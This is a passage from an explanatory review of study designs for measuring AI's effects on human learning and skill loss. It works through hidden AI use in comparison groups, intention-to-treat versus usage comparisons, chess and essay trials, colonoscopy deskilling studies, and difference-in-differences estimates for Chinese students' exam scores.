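The effect on a study depends on when people use the AI. In the earlier invented example, the AI group scored 55 on the final test and the comparison group 62, and people working with the AI scored 85. Assume that anyone in the comparison group who secretly practises with AI learns exactly as much as the AI group does, that anyone who secretly uses it in the final test scores 85, and that the people who cheat are otherwise typical of their group. Then:

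| Who secretly uses AI | AI group | Comparison group | Apparent learning effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 55.0 | 62.0 | −7.0 |
| 20% of the comparison group, during practice | 55.0 | 60.6 | −5.6 |
| 20% of both groups, in the final test | 61.0 | 66.6 | −5.6 |
| 30% of the AI group and 10% of the comparison group, in the final test | 64.0 | 64.3 | −0.3 |

If hidden users learn as the AI group does, hidden use during practice shrinks the difference between the groups, because some of the comparison group is getting the treatment. The apparent effect is then the true effect multiplied by the share of the comparison group that followed the rules, here 80%. The formula fails if hidden users learn differently. Suppose the AI group has a guided tutor that teaches as well as practising alone, so both groups should score 62, but 20% of the comparison group secretly uses an ordinary chatbot and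 scores 55. The comparison group's average falls to 60.6, and the guided tutor seems to have raised scores by 1.4 points when it had no effect.

Hidden AI use in the final test is a more serious problem, especially if people who have just spent weeks with a chatbot are more tempted to open one. It can make lost skill look like progress. If a group's average without AI fell from 50 to 44, but 20% of its members secretly used a chatbot and scored 85, the researchers would record an average of 52.2 and conclude that people had improved.

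Data from a mathematics placement test suggest that this happens. American universities use the test to place new students in courses, and some students take it under supervision on campus while others take it unsupervised. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require manipulating a graph on the screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem, relative to the graph problems, fell by 25% under supervision and rose by 85% without it. For a question that 60% of students would otherwise have answered correctly, that means about 53% with supervision and 74% without.

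A university that looked only at the unsupervised results would have concluded that its students were improving at word problems. The study did not observe AI use directly or randomly assign supervision, but a change in teaching or in the students is unlikely to explain why the two sets of results moved in opposite directions.

### Preventing and detecting hidden use

Supervision is the most effective remedy and the most demanding. Contractor and Reyes put two proctors in each computer lab, had students put their phones away, and recorded the essays as students wrote them to catch large blocks of text that appeared suddenly. Almost nobody in the no-AI group seems to have used a chatbot, although a detector flagged 12.8% of that group's text as AI-generated. The researchers think the flagged text came from a mixture of cheating, false alarms and students who naturally write like a chatbot.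 Everyone had to come to a lab at one college, which limits how many people can take part and who they are.

A supervised paper test is cheaper because it needs no computers, though somebody has to mark it. It suits mathematics and short written answers, but it is a poor way to test whether a programmer can find an error by running the code. It also does not prevent hidden AI use during practice at home.

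Recording what people do on the page takes little effort and works remotely. Xu and Malkin flagged people who had copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who had pasted something for every open question. In the Argentine experiment, 31% of the no-AI group left the page during the task, but so did 19% of the group that already had an AI, so leaving the page is weak evidence of hidden AI use. The researchers therefore also saved each answer every minute and looked for sudden jumps in length.

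These records miss anyone who reads an answer off a phone and clicks it. About half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which people can enter without pasting. Recording the whole screen catches more, but it intrudes on people's privacy and still doesn't show the phone. Blocking paste may do more harm than good. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of people may still have used AI, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that needed an explanation.

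Asking people afterwards whether they used AI is easy, but a denial is weak evidence. None of Xu and Malkin's 150 Prolific participants admitted to using it. People are more forthcoming about their general habits. According to Stanford GSB, about a third of the Prolific users in one survey said they had used AI to answer open-ended survey questions, after being promised that admitting it would not count against them.

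Asking people beforehand not to use AI may help a little. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the share of Prolific participants they flagged for AI use fell from 8% to none, but with 50 people in each group the difference could be chance. Researchers surveyed for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) worried that a warning might give people the idea of using AI.

A team that can supervise only one part of a study should supervise the final test, because hidden AI use there can erase the measured effect or make a loss look like a gain. Hidden use during practice usually makes the effect look somewhat smaller, and the team can estimate roughly how much from logs.

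### People who refuse to work without AI

Some people now refuse to work without AI. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI. That August, it began a larger experiment with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The programmers proposed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

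METR (2026) reported in February that the results had become unreliable. More programmers were declining to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they were holding back some tasks that they didn't want to do without it. Some were also less likely to finish tasks when METR did not allow AI, and one finished none of the tasks without AI.

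METR estimated that AI now cut the time per task by 18% for programmers from the first study and by 4% for new recruits, but both intervals included zero. It thinks the true savings are probably larger, because the missing people and tasks were those AI would have helped most. METR's cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 may also explain part of the reluctance to take part.

A programmer who declines to join or holds back a task does so before random assignment, so the comparison is still fair for the people and tasks that remain. But it no longer describes the heaviest AI users. A programmer who abandons a task after learning that he can't use AI makes the comparison unfair, as unequal dropout does.

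METR measured speed, not learning, but a learning study faces the same difficulty because it needs a comparison group that practises without AI and an unassisted test for everyone. The problem may be worst for studies of deskilling. If heavy users are the most likely both to have lost skills and to refuse to take part, the researchers will recruit the people who have lost the least skill.

METR is considering running shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and using fixed tasks that participants can't choose. It is also considering assigning each programmer to use AI for all of their tasks or none, though it expects that more people would then refuse to take part. Learning researchers can avoid some of the selection by leaving AI out of their advertisements, as Contractor and Reyes did when they recruited for "a study on learning". That works for a one-hour session, but few people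 would accept eight weeks without AI if they found out only after signing up.

### When classmates share the AI

Comparing randomly assigned groups also requires that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else's results, but in a school it often does. If half a class has an AI tutor, a student who has it may explain a method to a friend in the comparison group or pass on the chatbot's answers, so the friend receives some of the treatment. This *spillover*, like hidden AI use during practice, usually makes the groups look more alike than they should.

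Contractor and Reyes kept the two groups in separate labs. Schools can't easily split a class for a whole term, so researchers randomly assign whole classes (*cluster randomisation*), as in the Turkish experiment and the trial across 19 universities. Friends in different classes can still share, and a teacher with classes in both groups may carry ideas from one to the other, as the tutors in the Eedi trial did. If either seems likely, researchers can assign whole schools.

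Cluster randomisation makes a study less precise. Students in a class share a teacher and a timetable, so their scores tend to be alike, and a second student from the same class adds less information than a student from another class. The effective number of students is:

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

N is the number of students, m is the number in each class, and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With 1,000 students in 50 classes of 20 and ρ = 0.1, the effective number of students is 1,000 / 2.9, or about 345. Doubling the size of every class would raise it only to about 408, while doubling the number of classes would raise it to about 690. A trial with 1,000 students in four classes would be nearly useless, because a single good teacher could produce the whole effect.

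## Assigned access and actual use

Researchers can randomly assign access to an AI, but participants usually decide how much to use it. Comparing participants by how they used the AI gives much weaker evidence about learning than comparing them by assigned access, because people who use it a lot may differ from the others in ways that also affect their scores.

Jing Liu of the University of Maryland worked on one study of each type. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes how 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona got access to an AI mathematics tutor called Goblins. Those who solved at least two problems a week with it scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. But students who practise more may be keener on mathematics, and might have done better anyway. For the other study, the researchers randomly chose which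 of 30 university instructors would add an AI tutor to their courses. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, report that final grades were 0.37 SD lower with the tutor than in other sections of the same course. This counts every student in those classes, whether or not they ever opened the tutor. (Course grades are not an unassisted test, so the loss is not strictly a learning effect.)

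An *intention-to-treat comparison* compares everyone as randomly assigned, whatever they actually did:

intention-to-treat effect = average score of everyone given access − average score of everyone not given access

The term comes from medical trials, where some patients never take the drug they were given.

An invented example shows why comparing users by how much they used the AI can go wrong. Suppose an AI has no effect on learning at all. Researchers give access to 100 people, half of whom will score 50 on the final test and half 70. The weaker people ask for more help:

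| | Heavy users | Light users | Everyone with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who will score 50 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| People who will score 70 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Average score | 54 | 66 | 60 |

Heavy users finish 12 points behind light users, although the AI had no effect. A comparison group with the same mix of people would also average 60, so the intention-to-treat estimate is correctly 0.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction. At Maryland, students in the bottom quarter for high-school grades generally used the tutor more than other students did. But Riedl and Bogert found in *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity* that stronger players on a large online chess platform asked for AI feedback more often. Researchers therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that heavy users are weaker.

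The intention-to-treat comparison averages over everyone given access, including people who never used the AI. If using an AI lowers people's scores by 8 points and a quarter of those with access use it, the intention-to-treat effect is only −2. That is the right number for a school deciding whether to offer the tool, but a small study could easily fail to detect it. Dividing it by the share of users, −2 / 0.25 = −8, gives the effect on users, as long as nobody in the comparison group uses the AI and access has no effect on people who don't use it. The second condition may not have held in the Maryland classes with the tutor. Participation in online course activities fell by 0.90 SD in those classes, so even students who ignored the tutor may have had fewer classmates to discuss the course with.

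### Heavy users and matched non-users

Wu and colleagues ran a logic-puzzle experiment that varied how much an AI revealed, and compared people by both assigned group and actual use. Differences between the assigned groups in the final phase were small or uncertain. The researchers then sorted people by how often they had asked for help. Of the 90 people who could ask, 30 never did, 36 asked on up to 40% of the puzzles (light users), and 24 asked on more than that (heavy users).

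The researchers used *propensity score matching* to pair each heavy user with a non-user who had been about as fast and accurate in the first phase. A statistical model estimated from first-phase scores how likely each person was to become a heavy user, and the researchers chose the non-user whose estimate was closest to the heavy user's. They matched light users in the same way.

In the final phase, heavy users placed 4.15 of the six objects correctly and took 116 seconds per puzzle, while their matches placed 4.99 correctly in 78 seconds. Light users were about as fast as their matches and slightly more accurate (4.95 against 4.61, p = 0.08).

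Matching deals with the differences that the first phase measured. These were real, at least among people whose AI revealed three positions. Those who had started in the weaker half asked for help on 37% of the puzzles, and those in the stronger half on 22%. But matching can't deal with anything that the first phase did not measure:

- Someone who gets bored halfway through may ask for more help and also do badly at the end, with or without an AI.
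- Someone who is slow to pick up the puzzles may ask for help for that reason. Her slow learning then causes the requests, and not the other way round.
- The first phase could contain as few as four puzzles, so equal scores don't guarantee equal ability. If heavy users are weaker on the whole, part of the later gap may be regression to the mean.

The non-users are also a difficult comparison group because they included both the 42 people in the control group, who had no AI, and the 30 who had access to it but chose not to use it. Those 30 may have been unusually persistent.

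The weak results by assigned group don't show that heavy use was harmless. Heavy users made roughly 2.2 correct placements a minute at the end, compared with 3.8 for the people matched to them. Even if the AI caused the whole gap, it would have lowered the average of all 90 people with access by only about 0.4, because most of them were not heavy users. Groups of 42 to 47 people are too small to reliably show a difference of that size.

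Dividing people by their baseline scores, as in the GRE experiment, is a safer way to look for differences between them. Among people who started in the weaker half, those with the AI that revealed three positions finished at 2.63 correct placements a minute, compared with 3.36 for those without AI. In the stronger half, the figures were 5.19 and 4.82. The AI may therefore have held back weaker people and helped stronger ones. Wu and colleagues found that the gap between the halves was significant with the AI (p < 0.01) and not quite significant without it (p = 0.06), but these results don't test whether the AI widened the gap. With only about 20 people in each half of each group, the widening could easily be due to chance.

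### Changing the price of help

In their later experiment, with 124 people, Wu and colleagues varied the price of help. People earned a point for each solved puzzle. In the middle phase, each request revealed the position of one object and cost 0.1 points in the low-price group and 0.18 in the high-price group. Researchers can randomly assign a price that makes relying on an AI more or less attractive, though they can't easily make people rely on it to a set degree.

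| | No AI | High price | Low price |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42 | 39 | 43 |
| Average number of requests | none possible | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| Gain from first to last phase, in correct placements per minute | 1.95 | 1.66 | 1.32 |

The gains shrink as help gets cheaper, as they would if easy help reduced learning. However, Wu and colleagues used one-sided tests at the 10% level for two findings, that people made more requests at the low price and that the low-price group gained less than the group without AI. A one-sided test looks for a difference only in the predicted direction, and at the 10% level, chance alone produces a "significant" result one time in ten. With the usual two-sided test at the 5% level, chance produces a significant difference in that direction only one time in forty. By that test, the p-values would be about 0.14 for the requests and 0.20 for the gains, so neither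 difference would be significant.

The low-price group's slower answers in the last phase, at equal accuracy, are better supported (p = 0.01).

Wu and colleagues also compared people by whether they had asked for help. The 75 people who made no requests, 42 without AI and 33 who had it but never asked, improved from 2.03 to 3.86 correct placements a minute, a rise of 90%. The 49 who did ask finished at 3.42. This comparison has the same weakness as the heavy-user comparison, because it compares the final rates of people who chose to ask with those of people who chose not to or couldn't.

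Wu and colleagues excluded 26 of the 150 people they recruited, 8 of them because their reported AI use didn't match the log. The mismatch rule could remove only people who had access to the AI, so it could have affected one group more than another.

### A model of hidden ability

Wu and colleagues then used a Bayesian statistical model to examine which behaviour in the middle phase was associated with learning. A Bayesian model starts from an assumption about which values are plausible, in this case a loose one, and updates it with the data. The model treats ability as *latent*, meaning that researchers can't observe it directly and have to infer it from accuracy and speed.

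Each person has a starting ability, θ₁. The average is 0, and 1 means one SD above average. It affects two measurements in the first phase:

accuracy₁ ~ Normal(μ_A + θ₁, σ_A)

log time₁ ~ Normal(μ_R − θ₁, σ_R)

The notation "~ Normal(m, s)" means that a measurement follows a bell curve with mean m and SD s. For a person of average starting ability, μ_A is the expected accuracy and μ_R is the expected logarithm of response time. σ_A and σ_R are the amounts of noise. Ability has a minus sign in the second line because more able people should take less time. Using both measurements should give a better estimate than using either alone.

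The next equation describes δ, the change in a person's ability between the first phase and the last:

δ ~ Normal(α₀ + α_θ × θ₁ + α_solo × Solo, σ_δ)

The *solo share* is the fraction of the time on a puzzle that a person works before asking for help, averaged over the puzzles in the middle phase. If she doesn't ask, all her time up to her final answer counts. Wu and colleagues rescaled it so that 0 is the average and 1 is one SD above it. The α terms measure the average change, how the change varies with starting ability, and how it varies with solo share. The change can be negative, which means the person got worse.

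A person's final ability is her starting ability plus the change, and it determines her scores in the last phase just as her starting ability did in the first:

θ₃ = θ₁ + δ

accuracy₃ ~ Normal(μ_A + θ₃, σ_A)

log time₃ ~ Normal(μ_R − θ₃, σ_R)

The μ and σ values are the same in both phases, so any general improvement in scores appears in the model as a gain in ability. That is reasonable only if the puzzles were equally hard in both phases, as Wu and colleagues designed them to be.

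| | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average change (α₀) | 0.668 | 0.485 to 0.851 |
| Starting ability (α_θ) | −0.531 | −0.756 to −0.307 |
| Solo share (α_solo) | 0.125 | 0.002 to 0.246 |

At an average solo share, a person of average starting ability improved by about 0.67, someone who started one SD below average by about 1.20 (0.668 + 0.531), and someone who started one SD above by about 0.14. A solo share one SD above average was associated with a further gain of 0.125, about a fifth of the average improvement. Each extra minute of working alone, out of 20, was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% shorter response times in the last phase.

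When Wu and colleagues replaced the solo share with the number of requests, the estimate was nearly zero (0.0004, with an interval from −0.122 to 0.124). Someone who thinks hard about a puzzle before asking for three positions has a higher solo share than someone who immediately asks for one, despite making more requests. The results would make sense if AI reduces learning when it replaces a person's own thinking, however often they ask for help.

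However, the evidence for this is thin. The interval for the solo share barely excludes zero. When Wu and colleagues added the assigned groups to the model, the estimate fell from 0.125 to 0.114 and its interval, −0.017 to 0.245, included zero. People without AI automatically had a high solo share, so some of the original estimate probably reflected the difference between having an AI and not having one. Wu and colleagues also fitted each version of the model to four-fifths of the participants and used it to predict the scores of the rest. The version with the solo share predicted best, but by a modest margin.

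Wu and colleagues call the result an association because participants chose how long to work before asking. Someone who enjoys puzzles may wait longer and learn more. The model adjusts for starting ability but not for enjoyment, patience or tiredness, so it has the same limits as matching. It also counts slower work as lower ability. If the low-price group worked more slowly because they had become more careful, the model would underestimate their learning.

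*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* suggests that AI tools could delay help or ask people to make a first attempt. To find out whether these features work, researchers have to assign them at random. The paper distinguishes the kind of help that researchers assign from the thinking that people actually do, since people can use a hint without thinking or check a full answer carefully. According to the paper, experiments have randomised the kind of help but not the thinking. Shen and Tamkin's programmers, for example, chose their own ways of using the AI.

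### Chess players with a help button

In *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025), Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani randomly assigned the kind of help participants received. According to Glessmer's *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (2026), they recruited 216 chess club members for 12 weeks of online training at home. All had trained for at least a year, about half were 18 or younger, and they could earn up to $150 in bonuses.

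Everyone played against a chess program set to their level. According to the project's web page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the software alerted players when a position had a best move to find, without revealing it. After they moved, it either confirmed that they had found the best move or showed them what they had missed and why. One group, called self-regulated, could also press a button to see the best move at any time. The other group, called system-regulated, had only the automatic alerts and feedback.

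After 12 weeks, players with the button had improved by 30% and those without it by 64%, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On-Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. The players with the button had done better during training, but the others eventually caught up. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the difference in learning persisted in tests weeks after training ended.

The researchers assigned access to the button but not how often people clicked it, so differences in keenness between frequent and infrequent clickers can't explain the result. But both groups had an AI, so the result shows the effect of adding the button, not of using AI at all. Poulidis and colleagues also found that both groups improved more than players who had not taken part. This suggests that the button group learned less than the other group rather than lost skill, though the non-participants were not randomly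 assigned, and coaches had been reminding the participants to practise.

Part of the loss came from practising less. Players with the button completed 24% fewer training games. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, it would have fallen from 64% to about 49%. It fell to 30%, which suggests that they also learned less from each game, though this calculation is rough.

INSEAD Knowledge reports that the harm came from requests in positions that were difficult but manageable for the player, while requests in very easy or very hard positions made little difference. This is plausible, since a player's own effort should help most in manageable but difficult positions, but it is weaker evidence than the main result because players chose when to click. The evidence on motivation is stronger because it uses the hours players spent on chess each week before the training. Those who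 had spent more hours were harmed less by having the button, but they were still harmed. Stronger players were no better protected than weaker ones.

Unlike the Turkish students, many of these players noticed that they were learning less. One told the researchers that the button "won't win me games against humans later on". The players still used it more over time, from about 5 requests a game in the first week to 11 in the last. When asked what training they would like in future, 40% of the players with the button chose the option with no tips, the most popular choice in that group.

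Other evidence is more favorable to help on demand. In the Berlin experiment by Fischer and colleagues, students with unrestricted access to a tutor did better than those who had to read first. *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* (2025), a meta-analysis of older tutoring software, links hints on request to larger learning gains. It also notes that students who are poor at managing their own learning may click through the hints to get the answer. The type of help may explain the difference, since the chess button showed the solution while the Berlin tutor helped students understand a text. The Berlin session also lasted only 25 minutes, which left little time for a habit to develop.

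### Drafting first or adopting the AI's text

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Borrowed or kept?*, went a step further and assigned whole ways of working. They randomised 900 Chinese-speaking students and early-career workers, recruited online. Everyone wrote a short baseline essay without AI, and then a longer one on whether cities should ban private cars from their centres or whether the working week should be four days. They wrote the longer essay in one of three ways:

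- The *draft-first* group could not open the AI until they had submitted their own position and an outline of three to five points. They then had to compare their points with the AI's, note a disagreement and rewrite the text in their own words.
- The *adopt* group were told to have the AI generate the arguments and paragraphs, and to change as little as possible.
- The third group wrote without AI.

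Both AI groups used the same model with the same hidden instructions, so they differed only in how they worked. After 15 to 20 minutes, everyone wrote an essay on the other topic without AI. Two raters who didn't know each writer's group scored the reasoning from 1 to 7.

| Reasoning in the final essay | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt group compared with no AI | −0.38 | −0.59 to −0.18 |
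| Draft-first group compared with no AI | +0.21 | 0.01 to 0.41 |
| Draft-first group compared with adopt group | +0.59 | p < 0.0001 |

The loss in the adopt group was 0.28 SD. The draft-first group's small lead over the group without AI was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing three outcomes, so they don't claim that drafting first is better than working alone.

Not everyone worked as instructed. About 77% of the draft-first group submitted an acceptable outline. That group kept 32% of the AI's suggestions unchanged, compared with 73% in the adopt group. The main analysis counts people in their assigned groups regardless. In a *per-protocol* analysis, which leaves out people who didn't follow the instructions, the adopt group's loss was slightly larger, at −0.41. Leaving those people out makes the comparison depend partly on people's own choices, so this analysis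 is a useful check but a poor substitute for the main one.

The main analysis covers 659 of the 900 people, so Liu, Guo and colleagues call it a *modified* intention-to-treat analysis. They excluded 20% of the draft-first group, 24% of the adopt group and 35% of the group without AI. Most of the difference came from 69 people in the group without AI whose essays looked AI-written to the researchers. This was a judgment about style, and it could exclude people only from that group.

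The result held when the researchers added excluded people back into the analysis. Among all 805 people who wrote a final essay, the loss in the adopt group was −0.41. For all 900, they used *multiple imputation*, which fills in each missing score several times with plausible values predicted from the rest of the data, and got −0.39. The loss stopped being significant only if they assumed that people with missing scores would have written unusually well in the adopt group and unusually badly in the group without AI. The exclusions are therefore unlikely to have caused the result.

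Compared with their own baseline essays, the adopt group's scores fell by 0.49 points, while the group without AI hardly changed (−0.02) and the draft-first group gained 0.17. Liu, Guo and colleagues don't call this deskilling, because a test 15 to 20 minutes later may have caught people who were still in the habit of accepting whatever text appeared. (Gain scores also exaggerate the loss a little here, since the adopt group happened to start 0.15 points ahead of the group without AI.)

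Lack of practice is another possible explanation. The group without AI had just written an essay from scratch, and the adopt group had not. The researchers argue that if warming up were the only cause, the group without AI should have outscored the draft-first group, which it didn't. But the draft-first group had also planned and rewritten an essay, so they had warmed up too. Liu, Guo and colleagues suggest adding a fourth group that does something unrelated during the first task.

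The experiment can't show which part of drafting first mattered, because the people who did it came up with their own ideas, looked for disagreements, rewrote the text and worked about a minute longer than the adopt group. Researchers could separate some of these by keeping time and effort equal and varying only who writes the argument. They could also have people draft a position and then read a counterargument written by a person, to test whether the AI matters. Both AI groups worked in ways that few people would choose, so the size of the difference is weak evidence about ordinary use.

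Asking people to do more of the thinking can also fail. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a semester-long trial in which Alsaiari and colleagues randomly assigned 329 students to different kinds of AI feedback. The odds that students revised their work were about three times as high when the AI told them what to change as when it only prompted them to reflect. Beginners often didn't know what to do with the prompts, and feedback that combined both approaches worked best. Students can revise without learning, but they can't learn much from a prompt they don't act on.

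## Before-and-after evidence from schools, universities, clinics and workplaces

Hospitals, schools and companies have used AI for years outside experiments, and they keep records of how many polyps a doctor finds, what marks a student gets or how long a customer-service chat takes. Researchers can use these records to look for learning or deskilling over much longer periods than most experiments cover. They have to find substitutes in the records for a baseline, a test without AI and, if possible, a comparison group, and each substitute depends on an assumption that may be wrong.

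### Polyp detection after AI arrived

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera, looking for growths such as adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI detection systems analyze the video and mark suspicious spots on the screen. Hospitals judge doctors by their *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had the AI. The researchers compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with unassisted colonoscopies from the three months after.

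| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, on colonoscopies without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, on colonoscopies with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of 6.0 points has a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5, according to the HMP Global Learning Network. That interval comes from treating all 1,443 colonoscopies as independent, but only 19 doctors performed them, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times the earlier odds.

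This study compared different patients before and after the AI arrived and had no comparison group, so the result shows deskilling only if nothing else that affects detection changed at the same time. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall in detection. Workload is another possible cause. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the three months after the AI arrived, 74% more than in the three months before, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed.

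In the last row of the table, the Polish doctors found fewer adenomas with the AI than they had found without it a few months earlier. Randomised trials have usually found that AI raises detection, in one case from 40.4% to 54.8%, as Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?*. The drop therefore suggests that something besides the doctors' skill may have changed, such as the patients or working conditions, unless they had lost so much skill that the AI could not make up for it. Sánchez classes the result as a signal from a single study that is open to confounding.

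Other doctors accepted the fall but disputed what it meant. In a letter that shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that when a tool reliably does one part of the job, doctors may shift their attention to other parts. A doctor who trusts the AI to spot polyps might spend more effort on exposing the whole bowel lining. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI fails, and recommend regular practice with it switched off. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov point to an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled less over the bowel wall when they had AI. Doctors who get used to waiting for a marker might search less thoroughly without one.

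Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied in the same issue that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that the field needed trials with proper control conditions. They also argued that trials favouring AI could overstate its benefit if the same doctors perform colonoscopies with and without it, because using AI may have weakened their unassisted skill and so lowered detection in the comparison group. In the Polish figures, detection with AI was 2.9 percentage points higher than in unassisted colonoscopies from the same period, but 3.1 points lower than before AI was introduced.

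### A follow-up in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. The researchers counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres because doctors can record these without waiting for a laboratory to confirm what they are.

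| Colonoscopies with at least one such polyp | Before AI | With AI | After the AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's performance changed significantly between the first and last phases, and Pedersen and colleagues concluded that the doctors had neither gained nor lost skill.

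The inexperienced doctors' average detection rate kept over half of its gain, mostly because the doctors who found more polyps did a larger share of the colonoscopies in the last phase. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer in that phase, and all three had below-average detection rates to begin with. If every doctor had kept exactly the same rate as in the first phase, the group's average would still have risen to 35.8%. Using a model that allowed for differences between doctors, Pedersen and colleagues found an odds ratio of 1.03 between the first and last phases, where 1 means no change.

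A change in the mix of patients can have a similar effect. In the first two phases, doctors found polyps in 56% of patients who came for a check-up after an earlier polyp or cancer, and in 30% of those who came because of symptoms. If the check-up group's share of all patients fell by 10 percentage points and the symptom group's share rose by the same amount, the detection rate would fall by about 2.7 points with no change in anyone's skill. The Polish study adjusted for age and sex, but a shift in why patients came could still account for part of the fall in detection it reported.

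The Norwegian result also doesn't rule out harm from AI. For experienced doctors, the interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in Poland. The inexperienced doctors should have been improving anyway, since their last phase came on average 17 months after their first. The study had no comparison group that went without AI over those months, so normal improvement could have hidden a loss.

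In a Polish study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked back at six doctors who had trained either with or without AI and later worked independently. According to the full title, quality was better after training with AI, but with only six doctors, one or two talented trainees could produce that result.

### Difference-in-differences

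A comparison group would have helped the Polish researchers even without random assignment. Suppose that other clinics never introduced the AI, and that their detection rate fell from 30% to 26% over the same months, perhaps because every hospital was catching up on delayed appointments. The calculation, called *difference-in-differences*, subtracts the change at these invented clinics from the change at the clinics with AI:

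(22.4 − 28.4) − (26 − 30) = −6 + 4 = −2 points

Four of the six points would then not be due to AI. The two sets of clinics need not start at the same level, because the method compares only changes. It assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that the clinics with AI would have changed by as much as the others without it. Comparing gain scores requires the same assumption when people are not randomly assigned. Nobody can observe what would have happened without AI, but researchers with several earlier measurements can check whether the groups changed by similar amounts before it was introduced.

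### Chinese students who started using AI

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, applied this method to 26,811 students aged roughly 12 to 18 in one county in central China. The local education authority supplied up to 30 months of exam scores, along with homework scores and the times students opened and submitted assignments. In June 2025 it also asked the students when they had first used generative AI. The share who had used it rose from almost none in September 2022 to about 80%.

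Each student's baseline is their own scores from the month before they started using AI, and the test without AI is a monthly closed-book exam. The comparison group is the one-fifth of students who had not started using AI by June 2025.

Students started in different months (*staggered adoption*), so Strömberg and colleagues handle each starting month separately. For students who started in March 2024, they measure the change in scores from February 2024 to each later month and subtract the change over the same period among students who never started. They average the results across starting months for each number of months since starting.

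An ordinary regression that throws all the months together can go wrong, as these invented scores show. Each student loses 5 points a month after starting to use AI:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started after month 1 | 100 | 95 | 90 | 85 |
| Started after month 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Never started | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Between months 3 and 4, the late starter loses 5 points and the student who never started loses none, so comparing them correctly gives an estimated effect of −5. But the early starter also loses 5 points that month, so comparing the late starter with the early starter gives an estimate of 0. AI then looks harmless because it is harming both students at the same rate. An ordinary regression mixes the two comparisons. In the Chinese data, it gives an average loss of 10.4%, while the method that avoids this problem gives 13.5%.

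Six to ten months after students started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher and they finished assignments in about 45 minutes instead of 64, but their exam scores were 20% lower. Exam scores were 5% lower among students who reported using AI for up to an hour a week and 30% lower among those who reported five hours or more.

The drop in scores is a learning shortfall rather than deskilling, because the monthly exams mostly cover recent lessons. A student whose score falls from 100 to 80 has learned less of the new material, but the exams don't show whether she has lost anything she knew before.

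#### What the percentages mean

The 20% is relative to students' average score before they used AI. It does not mean 20 exam points or 20% of students. Strömberg and colleagues also express it as 1.4 standard deviations (SD). In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes calls this extraordinarily large for education research and compares it with a gain of 0.31 SD from an AI tutoring programme in Nigeria.

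Much of the size of the 1.4 SD loss comes from the choice of SD. The researchers averaged each student's scores across seven to nine subjects, and these averages vary less between students than scores in one subject do, because a student who is weak in physics may be strong in history. On their scale, where 100 is the average score before AI, the SD is about 15 points for the all-subject average and 26 for mathematics. The 20-point loss in the all-subject average is therefore about 1.4 SD, while the slightly larger 22-point loss in mathematics is only 0.84 SD. Most education studies test a single subject, so 0.84 is the fairer figure to compare with theirs.

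Strömberg and colleagues note that the Turkish mathematics experiment found a similar percentage loss, 17%. In standard deviations, however, the Chinese loss in mathematics is around four times as large as the Turkish loss, which was about 0.2 SD.

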